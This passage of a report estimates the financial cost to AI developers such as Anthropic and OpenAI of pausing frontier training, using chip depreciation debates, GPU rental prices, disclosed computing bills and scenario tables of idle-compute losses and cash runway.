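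Amazon and Meta revised their estimates of how long their machines would remain useful within weeks of each other, but in opposite directions, and critics took this as proof that managers can pick whatever number suits them. Cooper disagrees, because a useful life is how long a particular company expects to use a machine, and companies replace machines on different schedules. For instance, Meta uses its chips for its own products, while Amazon has to rent many of its chips to customers who can choose newer ones.

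A company that assumes too long a useful life for its equipment has to record the missing depreciation later. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it decided to retire early. When a company shortens its estimate of a machine's life, it spreads the remaining accounting value over the shorter time left and does not correct past years. If the owner of the $35,000 chip cuts its life from six years to five after three years, the charge rises from $16 a day to $24. This would raise the apparent cost of a pause by half, even though the chip itself had not changed.

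Cooper criticizes US accounting rules because they don't require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, even if some wear out or become outdated much sooner than others. The depreciation charge in the early years may therefore be too low even if the estimated average life is about right.

### The dispute over useful lives

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, accused the big cloud companies of understating their depreciation. He estimated that they would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice a common modern fraud. He argued that the companies were depreciating their equipment over longer periods while buying chips with product cycles of only two to three years.

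Nvidia's faster release schedule supports part of this. In 2024 the company said it would release a new AI chip every year instead of every two. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the new Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100 (DSHR's Blog, 2025). Huang was selling Blackwells at the time, so his remark is weak evidence of the H100's value.

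*AI Chip Lifespans*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, argues that old chips would still sell, but at prices too low to justify five- or six-year lives. A buyer of used H100s needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and the companies that have these are mostly the ones that would be selling.

On the other side, Fortune (2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro considers the fears overstated and that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full use. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, has said that GPUs shipped six years ago are still running, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). In the same article, David Bader estimates that a GPU is good for training for 18 to 24 months and can then answer users' questions for about five more years. If he is right, a six-year total life is reasonable, but the chip is worth much more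 to a frontier developer early in that life.

Remarks by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, support both sides of the debate over how fast AI chips lose value. Friedman's *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News* quotes him as not wanting to get "stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation". Rajgopal reports that a year later, in November 2026, Nadella said software can keep old hardware productive for longer. The two remarks are compatible, since an old chip can be worth running even if its owner wishes they had waited for a better one.

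Both sides rely too much on weak evidence. Owners can keep using old chips after new ones arrive, so a two-year product cycle is weak evidence of when they will retire their machines. And as Rajgopal argues, an old chip that still works does not prove that the accounts are right, because its work may be worth very little. Prices are a better test of how fast chips lose value.

### What H100s have earned

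The H100 has the longest useful price history of the recent chips. Its rent started at about $4.70 an hour, passed $8 during the 2023 rush, and then fell to around $2, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed transactions for October 2026.

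| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70, then over $8 | Market rates |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed transactions |

The measures differ, so only the rise from $1.70 to $2.35 compares like with like. The median advertised rent in October 2026, for example, was $3.53, well above the transaction price. Still, H100s were clearly earning more in 2026 than in late 2025, despite being a year older. According to SemiAnalysis, some owners renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, though the firm also helps arrange such rentals and so has some interest in a busy market.

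H100 rental income is evidence against the claim that AI chips last only two or three years. If an H100 rents for an average of $2.74 an hour and is busy 80% of the time, it brings in $53 a day. That is more than the $32 a day needed to write off a $35,000 chip over three years, although the owner also has to pay for the server, the building and the electricity. An H100 that went into service in early 2023 was nearly four years old by late 2026 and still far from worthless.

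But rents rose because of a shortage, which hides the chips' continuing obsolescence. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by release date and tracks the median advertised rent for each group.

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 | Share of the newest group's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | — |
| 2020–2023, including the H100 | $1.35 | $1.60 | Fell from 64% to 29% |
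| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | Fell from 83% to 19% |

The middle group earned slightly more than before but fell far behind the newest chips. The percentages are rough because the set of listings changes from month to month and the newest group contains more recent models now than it did in 2024. H100 owners appear to have gained from a strong market while their chips continued to age. If supply caught up with demand, the chips' value could fall quickly.

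The oldest group provides some support for both sides. These chips, at least six years old, were still advertised for $1.06 an hour, which is probably several times what their electricity costs, but their rent had dropped 40% in two years during a general shortage.

### Newer chips and long contracts

Rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December 2026, according to data from the index provider Ornn in CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). At that rate, a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. This is plausible, because nine months' rent comes to $59,000 per chip, close to the $60,000 of hardware per chip in the ledger. The calculation assumes the chip is rented every hour and leaves out running costs.

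There were also signs of weakness in the rental market. Rents for the B300, the B200's successor, fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic handed back some chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. One bad month doesn't establish a trend, but rents so far above the cost of the machines are unlikely to last six years.

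Long contracts give a better idea of what buyers and sellers expect. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a GB300 cost $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract but only about $4.00 at a price fixed for six years. If the six-year price is the average of the rents people expect in each year, they expect rents to fall by about 22% a year, to $2.00 in the sixth. The decline they expect is probably a little slower, since an owner accepts a lower price in return for certainty, but it is still close to the 28% a year that Cottier and colleagues derived from hardware progress.

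Cape Fear Advisors finds an even larger gap between short and long contracts. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million per megawatt per year, while a set of five-year contracts pays $9.7–18.7 million. Some of the five-year contracts may have been signed before the shortage, so the gap may not be due only to expectations that rents will fall.

Nvidia has also promised to rent machines from some smaller cloud companies if nobody else will. In an example that Nishball and colleagues place near the low end of the range, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour in the first year and an average of $2.36 over six years. That would cover the cloud company's debt payments but leave it with roughly no profit. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but it would lose money on this guarantee if GB300s became worthless after three years.

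### Resale prices and scarce power

Used-chip prices would be a more direct test than rents, because a buyer pays for everything the chip might still earn, but few reliable prices exist. Rajgopal warns that the market is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Nishball and colleagues say lenders lack a good reference price for used GPUs. For now, lenders mostly rely on a strong company's promise to pay. The five-year repayment of the debt on Anthropic's TPUs suggests those lenders don't want to depend on what the machines earn in a sixth year.

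Owners who can't get more electricity might scrap old chips that are still profitable to make room for new ones. An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and rents for $2.74 an hour. A B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, draws about 1.8 kilowatts and rents for $9.52, so it earns about two and a half times as much per kilowatt. CITP Blog predicted that once Blackwell was widely available, H100s would be uneconomic at any rent where power was scarce. In early 2026, AI developers instead renewed their H100 clusters. This may be partly because new chips often need different buildings and cooling, so owners can't simply swap them in.

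### Wear and obsolescence

Obsolescence continues during a pause, but wear depends partly on use. Heat slowly damages the chip and its memory, and fans and pumps wear out. A pause reduces this wear, though switching machines off and on strains some parts because they cool and reheat.

Reduced wear from a pause matters only if the chip would otherwise have been used until it wore out. Tim DeStefano, quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, expects AI chips to break down after five to ten years but to make economic sense for only three to five. On those figures, a typical owner retires a chip while it still works, so an extra fortnight of physical life would be worth nothing.

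Some chips do fail early, and a pause may save a few. Suppose use destroys 5% of chips a year and a pause prevents all such failures. A 14-day pause would then save 96 of the 50,000 chips, worth $3.4 million at $35,000 each, while the cluster's hardware depreciates by $29 million. Warranty replacements would further reduce the owner's saving.

### Whether a paused day comes back

A paused day would be cheap if the owner could simply use it later. If a chip had a fixed number of working hours in it, two weeks of rest would add two weeks at the end of its life. But those weeks would come when newer chips had made its computing less valuable. For one hour of computing:

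**loss = v − g × v × (1 − d)ⁿ**

Here v is the value of the lost hour today, d is the yearly fall in rents, n is the number of years until the chip would have retired, and g is the share of the lost hour that the chip regains at the end of its life. If the chip retires on the same date with or without the pause, g is zero.

The example cluster's computing is worth $3.42 million a day, or $2.85 per accelerator-hour. If rents fall by 22% a year, an accelerator-hour will be worth $1.05 in four years. Each hour a chip is paused would therefore lose $1.80 of value if the chip could make up the whole hour then, or the full $2.85 if it could make up none of it.

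The next table gives the results for a 14-day pause of the whole cluster, assuming the chips have four years until retirement and no other work during the pause. The 14% rate is roughly the yearly rate at which the H100's rent fell from its initial $4.70 to $2.74.

| Yearly fall in rents | Loss if the chips regain all 14 days, $ million | Loss if they regain a tenth, $ million | Loss if they regain nothing, $ million |
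|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 43 | 48 |
| 14% | 22 | 45 | 48 |
| 22% | 30 | 46 | 48 |
| 28% | 35 | 47 | 48 |

Even the full-recovery column is too optimistic. If rents fall 22% a year, the extra fortnight would bring in $17.7 million, but the owner would spend about $8 million of that on electricity and maintenance. At 7% interest, the remaining $9.6 million, received in four years, is worth about $7 million today. The loss would then be around $41 million, compared with $48 million if the owner recovered nothing.

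The right-hand column is the most realistic for nearly all owners, because they retire chips when they need the space and power for better ones. It also applies to a tenant whose lease ends on a fixed date. An owner that runs its chips until they break might regain a little time, perhaps enough for the middle column to apply. So unless the chips do other work during the pause, almost all the computing they would have done in that time is lost.

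Whether a company depreciates its chips over three years or six does not affect this loss, which depends on chip rental prices. The accounting dispute matters to investors and to anyone who estimates the cost of a pause from the full daily depreciation charge.

### Prices that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the rents customers actually paid for one chip model through its fifth and sixth years, under contracts of similar length. The figures should include the hours when nobody rented the chips, because an advertised price of $1.06 overstates what a chip earns if it sits idle half the time. The H100s installed in early 2023 will reach five years in early 2028 and six in 2029, so nobody can run the full test yet.

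Sales records for complete used servers would also help if they included each server's age and condition. Companies could also publish how many chips of each age they own, how many are in use and how many they retired in the past year. Those figures would show whether a six-year life is realistic, even at a company like Meta that doesn't rent out its chips.

The six-year depreciation lives will look justified if H100s still earn well above their running costs in 2029, after the present shortage has eased. If owners start retiring them in large numbers in 2027, Burry will have been too pessimistic about the date but right that the accounts understated the cost.

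## The daily cost at 2025–2026 spending levels

The dispute over the useful lives of chips hardly affects the bill of a developer that rents its computing. Anthropic's accounts record what its suppliers charged, so they give a fairly firm value for C, the developer's daily computing cost. OpenAI has published much less, so estimating its C takes more guesswork.

Each input below is labeled "disclosed" if the company published the figure, "reported" if journalists or outside analysts did, and "assumed" if the value is a guess from indirect evidence.

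### Anthropic's daily bill

Anthropic's computing cost was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $61.5 million a day over 91 days. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, the cost rose to $9.863 billion in the third quarter, or $107 million a day.

The company's prospectus also lets us work out spending for most of the earlier quarters. Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months. Parekh reports that in the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of its $376 million in revenue, or about $0.94 billion. We can then find spending for the second and third quarters by subtraction.

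| Quarter | Computing cost, $ billion | $ million a day | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.94 | 10 | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| Q2 2025 | 1.39 | 15 | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| Q3 2025 | 2.05 | 22 | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| Q1 2026 | 3.3 | 37 | Calculated from disclosed figures |
| Q2 2026 | 5.6 | 61.5 | Disclosed |
| Q3 2026 | 9.86 | 107 | Disclosed |

The calculated quarterly figures agree with the published growth rates. Parekh puts the increase in computing costs at 300% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts it at 382% between the third quarters.

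The missing quarter is the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research that year and $2.7 billion on inference, based on figures that The Information reported. The total of $6.8 billion would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, or $26 million a day, which is between the daily figures for the quarters before and after it. The total averages $19 million a day over the year.

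The figure for the third quarter of 2026 includes the $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term computing. Without that, the bill would have been $4.9 billion, less than the whole bill for the second quarter, so Anthropic was probably buying some short-term computing in the spring too.

Anthropic hasn't said how large a premium it paid to get capacity quickly. In July 2026, a GB300 cost about 69% more per hour on a one-year contract than at a price fixed for six years. If Anthropic paid a similar premium, the same capacity would have cost about $85 million a day at long-term prices, and the other $22 million went toward getting it quickly. So some of the increase between the two quarters comes from higher prices, not from more machines that a pause could idle.

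These figures also follow accounting rules, which generally spread the rent on a long lease evenly over its term, so a quarter's expense can differ from the cash Anthropic paid. "Infrastructure" also probably includes some storage and ordinary servers that a training pause would hardly affect. Both problems seem small compared with the uncertainty about how much work stopped.

### Two first-half figures that conflict

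Press reports on the first half of 2026 give two figures for Anthropic's computing that can't both be right. Downing gives $8.9 billion for all computing, most of it for research. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure alone, which is more than Downing's total, plus $2.4 billion for serving customers.

The $8.9 billion figure is safer. It matches the computing and infrastructure line that EconoTimes quotes from the filing, and it equals the nine-month total minus the third-quarter figure.

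The $9.7 billion most likely covers all of Anthropic's research and development costs, including researchers' pay. Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply total operating expenses of $17.0 billion. Subtracting $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers leaves $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else, which is plausible for a company growing this fast.

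On that reading, the research computing can be estimated as follows:

**$8.9 billion of computing − $2.4 billion for customers = $6.5 billion for research**

If the whole $2.4 billion was computing, the remainder is 73% of the total, or $36 million a day over 181 days. This is consistent with Downing, who puts the customer share at less than a third. The estimate is somewhat too low if the $2.4 billion also includes costs such as customer support, and too high if Anthropic records the computing for free users elsewhere.

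The remaining $3.2 billion of research costs would then be pay, data and other expenses. Researchers' pay alone probably doesn't account for all of it, since the whole company's compensation was only $1.7 billion in the third quarter, when it had more staff.

Treating the $9.7 billion as research computing would inflate an estimate of the cost of a full research halt. The result would be $54 million a day, about 50% more than the $36 million above and more than Anthropic's average total costs per day in that half-year.

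### OpenAI's daily bill

OpenAI's latest accounts cover 2025. The journalist Ed Zitron, not OpenAI, made the audited statement public, and the Financial Times then verified it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft.

Treating OpenAI's payments to Microsoft as its computing bill gives about $17 billion, or $47 million a day. This includes a share of OpenAI's revenue, which isn't a computing cost, but omits the machines it rented from other companies. The ceiling is $93 million a day, which is the $34 billion divided by 365 and would leave nothing for staff.

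For 2026 there are no accounts, so C has to be assumed. Three rough methods give different answers:

| Method | Calculation | $ million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ratio of computing to revenue | $50 billion × 0.58 ÷ 365 | 79 |
| Growth continues at the 2024–2025 rate | $47 million × (17 ÷ 7) | 113 |
| OpenAI's own 2025 ratio of computing to revenue | $50 billion × 1.30 ÷ 365 | 178 |

The $50 billion is OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the Financial Times reported in October. The growth method starts from Epoch AI's estimate of $7 billion in computing costs for 2024 and gives an average for 2026. OpenAI's pauses came in August and September, when daily spending was probably a little above the year's average, so the estimates below use $120 million a day, with a range of $80–180 million.

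By the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was already large enough to make a bill of $120 million a day believable nine months later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity, which totaled the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. OpenAI's share, 2–3 million H100s, would rent for $82–122 million a day at the hourly price of $1.70 per chip on one-year contracts in October 2025. OpenAI was almost certainly paying less than that, because large buyers get better terms and newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

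### A check against single sites

The company totals can be checked against the cost of the 50,000-chip cluster, which came to $3.7 million a day for 100 megawatts, or $37 million a day per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's second-quarter bill would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts and its third-quarter bill for 2.9 gigawatts, or 2.3 gigawatts without the assumed premium for short notice.

Lake Mariner, the 378-megawatt site for Anthropic's TPUs, would cost about $14 million a day at the same rate once it is full of working machines. A run that filled the site would therefore account for 13% of a bill the size of Anthropic's in the third quarter. If the site stood idle for 14 days, the loss would be $194 million.

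Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX, for capacity already running at the two Colossus sites, cost about $41 million a day, enough to pay for 1.1 gigawatts at $37 million per gigawatt per day. At full price, the contract would have made up 38% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill. That share is high for one supplier but possible. A company total of $30 million a day would have been impossible, because this contract alone cost more at full price.

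This also helps in choosing s, the share of computing that a pause stops. A tenth of Anthropic's second-quarter bill is $6.2 million a day, which would pay for about 84,000 of the chips in the ledger, a reasonable size for a single frontier run.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below use Anthropic's second-quarter bill as the base because it is disclosed and short-term purchases probably distort it less than the third-quarter bill. All values of s and r are assumed.

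In the mildest case, Anthropic stops one run that uses 10% of its computing, and other work recovers 80% of the value. In the middle case, it stops all its frontier reinforcement learning, which uses 30% of its computing, and recovers half of the value. In the most severe case, all research computing, 70% of the total, stands idle.

The middle case in full is:

**$61.5 million × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = $9.2 million a day, or $129 million over 14 days**

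| What stops | s | r | Loss per day, $ million | Loss over 14 days, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, with most chips reused | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 17 |
| All frontier reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 129 |
| All research, with nothing reused | 0.7 | 0 | 43 | 603 |

No electricity savings come off these figures, because they would normally go to Anthropic's suppliers.

The most severe case costs 35 times as much as the mildest, although the company, the daily bill and the length of the pause are the same. Anyone who quotes a single cost for "a two-week pause" is choosing a point in this range, often without saying so.

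The severe case is also rather artificial. A company that stopped all its research would still have customers, and only an unusual pause would prevent it from moving any racks to serving them within two weeks. Recovering even a fifth of the value would reduce the loss to $482 million. The mildest case is much closer to what a developer could manage if it had planned for the pause.

### What the 2026 pauses may have cost

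Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for the idle time in its pauses, so these are outside estimates. OpenAI reported the lengths of its pauses, 14 and 11 days. The shares of its computing that stopped are rough ranges inferred from its descriptions of the work, with a third as the middle value for September.

The range for r is 0.2 to 0.8. Zero seems too low because OpenAI kept other research going in August and used some of the computing capacity for security tests in September. A value above 0.8 would be surprising for pauses that began with so little warning.

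| Input | Low-cost value | Middle value | High-cost value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's daily bill, $ million | 80 | 120 | 180 | Assumed from reported figures |
| OpenAI's stopped share, August | 7% | 15% | 28% | Assumed |
| OpenAI's stopped share, September | 14% | 33% | 56% | Assumed |
| Anthropic's daily bill, $ million | 107 | 107 | 107 | Disclosed |
| Anthropic's stopped share, summer | 0% | 2% | 7% | Assumed |
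| Redeployment share, r | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Assumed |

For OpenAI's August pause, the middle values give $120 million × 0.15 × (1 − 0.5) × 14 days, or $126 million. The same calculation for each pause gives:

| Pause | Low, $ million | Middle, $ million | High, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August, 14 days | 16 | 126 | 564 |
| OpenAI, September, 11 days | 25 | 218 | 887 |
| Anthropic, summer, assumed 28 days | 0 | 30 | 168 |

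The low and high columns are less likely than they look, because they require every input to be at its most or least favourable value at once. The middle column is only an estimate. Each of OpenAI's pauses probably cost between several tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars, and September's probably cost more than August's even though it was shorter.

The middle estimates for OpenAI add up to $344 million, or a little under three days of the company's total computing bill. If that bill had stayed at its 2025 average of $47 million a day, the same pauses would have cost about $49 million and $85 million. More than half of each middle estimate depends on spending growth that OpenAI has not confirmed.

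Anthropic's figure has the opposite weakness. Its daily bill is known almost exactly, but its stopped share may have been zero.

Anthropic's postponed pretraining run could cost more than any of these. If the run was to use 20% of the company's computing, six weeks of that computing would cost $900 million at the third-quarter rate. But a high r is easier to reach in a planned delay than in a sudden stop. The loss would be $90 million with r at 0.9 and $270 million with r at 0.7. Anthropic's computing bill has probably grown since September, which would raise all of these figures.

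### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle estimate of $218 million for OpenAI's September pause and changes one input at a time. The pause length goes up to 14 days because testing and reloading machines could take up to three days after the official end.

| Input changed | Range | Loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Length, T | 11 to 14 days | 218–277 |
| Daily bill, C | $80 million to $180 million | 145–327 |
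| Redeployment share, r | 0.8 to 0.2 | 87–348 |
| Stopped share, s | 14% to 56% | 92–370 |

For an outsider, s and r each change the cost estimate by a factor of four. The daily bill matters less, even though outsiders have to guess OpenAI's from year-old accounts. A lab would therefore help outsiders more by stating plainly which jobs stopped than by disclosing more about its finances.

Varying s and r separately understates the range of possible losses, because r tends to fall as s rises. The loss is $37 million if the stopped share is 14% and r is 0.8, but $591 million if the share is 56% and r is 0.2. Much of that difference could depend on whether pretraining continued in September.

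OpenAI can make a better estimate because it knows its bill, the length of the pause and which jobs it stopped. For the company, only r is seriously uncertain.

### The same pause in 2025 and 2026

Holding s and r constant shows how much the growth in spending alone has raised the cost of a 14-day pause at Anthropic.

| What stops | Q2 2025, $ million | Q2 2026, $ million | Q3 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
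| One run, with most chips reused | 4 | 17 | 30 |
| All frontier reinforcement learning | 32 | 129 | 225 |
| All research, with nothing reused | 150 | 603 | 1,050 |

The same pause cost four times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and by the third quarter it cost about seven times as much. Estimates of the idle cost therefore go out of date within months, and those based on 2025 accounts are already far too low.

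The $150 million estimate for a full research halt in 2025 is probably a little high, because Anthropic used a smaller share of its computing for research that year than in 2026. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies about $1.0 billion a year earlier. That would leave 56% of computing for research in the first half of 2025, so a 14-day halt in the second quarter would have cost about $120 million. By the same method, Anthropic's spending on research computing rose fivefold, from $7 million to $36 million a day, while its total computing bill rose less than fourfold.

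The pause has become cheaper relative to revenue, though. Two weeks without frontier reinforcement learning would have cost about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 but 1.1% a year later, because its sales grew much faster than its computing bill. The figure rose to 1.3% in the third quarter of 2026 as the expensive short-term computing arrived.

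## Whether developers could afford a long pause, and what would lower the bill

A two-week pause would cost Anthropic about 1% of a quarter's revenue, which is hardly a reason to ignore a pause trigger. A pause of several months is harder to judge because the company's expenses, its revenue and the other work available for the machines would all change during that time.

### Anthropic's income and cash

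Anthropic had revenue of $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $127 million a day, and an operating profit of $974 million, according to Rijo. The table compares its daily revenue with the costs of the three earlier pause scenarios.

| $ million a day | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127 | 184 |
| Operating profit or loss | 10.7 | −6.2 |
| Computing bill | 61.5 | 107 |
| Net idle loss: one run, with most chips reused | 1.2 | 2.1 |
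| Net idle loss: all frontier reinforcement learning | 9.2 | 16 |
| Net idle loss: all research, with nothing reused | 43 | 75 |

The middle scenario costs nearly as much per day as Anthropic's average daily operating profit in the second quarter. A pause would not have eliminated that profit, because Anthropic had already subtracted the rent in calculating it and would have owed the rent with or without a pause.

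Anthropic already accepts losses of this size in ordinary business. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and the cuts also reduced profit. A 14-day halt of all research would have cost about the same amount at the second-quarter rate.

The often-quoted figure of $131 billion for Anthropic's cash is correct if it includes short-term investments. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) lists $112 billion of cash and equivalents and $19 billion of short-term investments at the end of June. Three months later they were $95.6 billion and $36.3 billion, according to Sacra, so the total had barely changed. Anthropic could borrow another $14.8 billion under its credit agreements. It also earned $1.1 billion in interest on its savings in the first half of the year, or $6 million a day. That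 is about two thirds of the middle scenario's daily loss in the second quarter.

Some figures in the accounts make Anthropic look much poorer than it is. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that the company had a net loss of $104 billion in nine months, mostly from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives total liabilities of $117.5 billion. Much of that is probably the same notes, which turn into shares and need no repayment in cash.

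Anthropic planned to sell 801 million shares itself in its November stock market listing, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the final price of $83, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), those shares would raise $66.5 billion before fees. The Associated Press put the final offering at 980 million shares, so Anthropic probably received more.

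### How long the money would last

During a long pause, the amount of cash a developer uses depends on its contracts and on what its customers do:

**cash used in a year = contract payments + other cash costs − revenue**

Anthropic's contract payments are $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and average about $117 billion a year after that, through the end of 2030. Its other cash costs are roughly $18 billion a year, which is four times the third quarter's operating costs excluding computing, donation charges and stock-based pay.

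| Revenue during the pause | Cash used in the first year, $ billion | Years until savings run out | Years with $66.5 billion from the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the Q3 2026 level | 21 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Half that level | 55 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| None | 89 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Even with no customers, Anthropic could pay a year's bills from its savings. These results are rough because they leave out tax, interest and any computing Anthropic buys outside its present contracts, and because they spread the later payments evenly, although those payments probably rise each year.

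A developer would still earn some revenue during a training pause, but that revenue could fall quickly if rivals released better models. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing all five would put the company between the first two rows of the table.

OpenAI is less able to afford a long pause. Its annualised revenue is about $50 billion, or $137 million a day, and it probably spends around $120 million a day on computing. The Oracle contract alone would average $164 million a day, more than OpenAI's present revenue. In 2025 its costs exceeded its revenue by $21 billion, or $57 million a day. A pause that halted 30% of its computing would cost it $18 million a day if it recovered half the value of the halted computing.

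OpenAI's current cash balance is not public. The website Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. If it received all of that at the end of the month and has since lost money at twice the 2025 rate, it would have had about $94 billion left by the end of November, plus whatever it held before. The true figure could be much lower, since investors often pay for large rounds in instalments.

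Altman said in September that a stock market listing would be "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). OpenAI would therefore probably have to ask private investors for more money to sustain a long pause, without being able to tell them when its next model would arrive.

### Two weeks, a quarter and a year

The formula for the net idle loss multiplies a daily cost by the number of days, but the daily cost changes during a pause. In the next table, Anthropic halts 30% of its computing throughout the pause. Its daily bill starts at the third-quarter level of $107 million and rises steadily, averaging the $194 million a day that its contracts require over the first year. The values of r are assumptions.

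| Length of pause | Average daily bill, $ million | r | Net idle loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 107 | 0.5 | 225 |
| 90 days | 128 | 0.67 | 1,140 |
| 1 year, customers take most of the machines | 194 | 0.8 | 4,250 |
| 1 year, customer demand stalls | 194 | 0.4 | 12,700 |

Scaling the two-week loss up to a year would give $5.9 billion, which is more than the loss in one of the year-long cases and less than half the loss in the other.

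A two-week pause that halts 30% of a large developer's computing reduces its total for the quarter by less than 5%. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical developer has 7% of its machines idle at any time, so a loss of this size would not be far outside normal operations.

In a three-month pause, r rises because the days lost at each end are a smaller share of the total. By the end of the pause, the developer can also end contracts that require 90 days' notice, but only if it gives notice on the first day. A developer that waits two months to see how the safety work is going will pay five months' rent.

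During a year-long pause, equipment ordered beforehand keeps arriving. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's TPU racks, for example, as arriving in stages over a little more than a year. If use of Claude is still growing, Anthropic can serve customers with the new racks and buy less short-term computing. But Anthropic pays for the new racks as well as the idle ones if customers are leaving for newer models.

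Leaving SpaceX during a year-long pause could eventually save Anthropic up to $102 million a day, far more than the $35 million a day lost in the table's worst case. But leaving would make sense only if customer demand had fallen a lot.

### Why the 2026 pauses say little about long ones

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some idle time in 2026, so the cost did not prevent a partial pause of a few weeks. But neither company stopped developing frontier models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* points out. Companies are also most likely to pause the work that is cheapest to stop, so these pauses probably cost less than those a strict pause trigger would require.

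Pausing can also save a company money by keeping researchers from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. A year-long pause might instead drive away researchers who joined to train new models. Freedman expects market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment to determine how long such efforts last.

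A developer can also avoid the cost of a pause by changing the rules that call for one. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework when it announced the August pause. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety measures for more capable models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Its computing then cost about $37 million a day, and it raised $30 billion that month, so it probably didn't drop the commitment for lack of money to cover idle machines.

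### Anthropic's position on slowing down alone

Anthropic cites competition as its reason for not slowing down alone. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Buntz, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, 2026). Its conditions were that developers around the world agree and that somebody enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

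Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the post for Anthropic, compared such an agreement to nuclear arms treaties but thought it would be harder to verify, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. According to 杨, in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*, they also warned that a developer that continued while others paused might take the lead.

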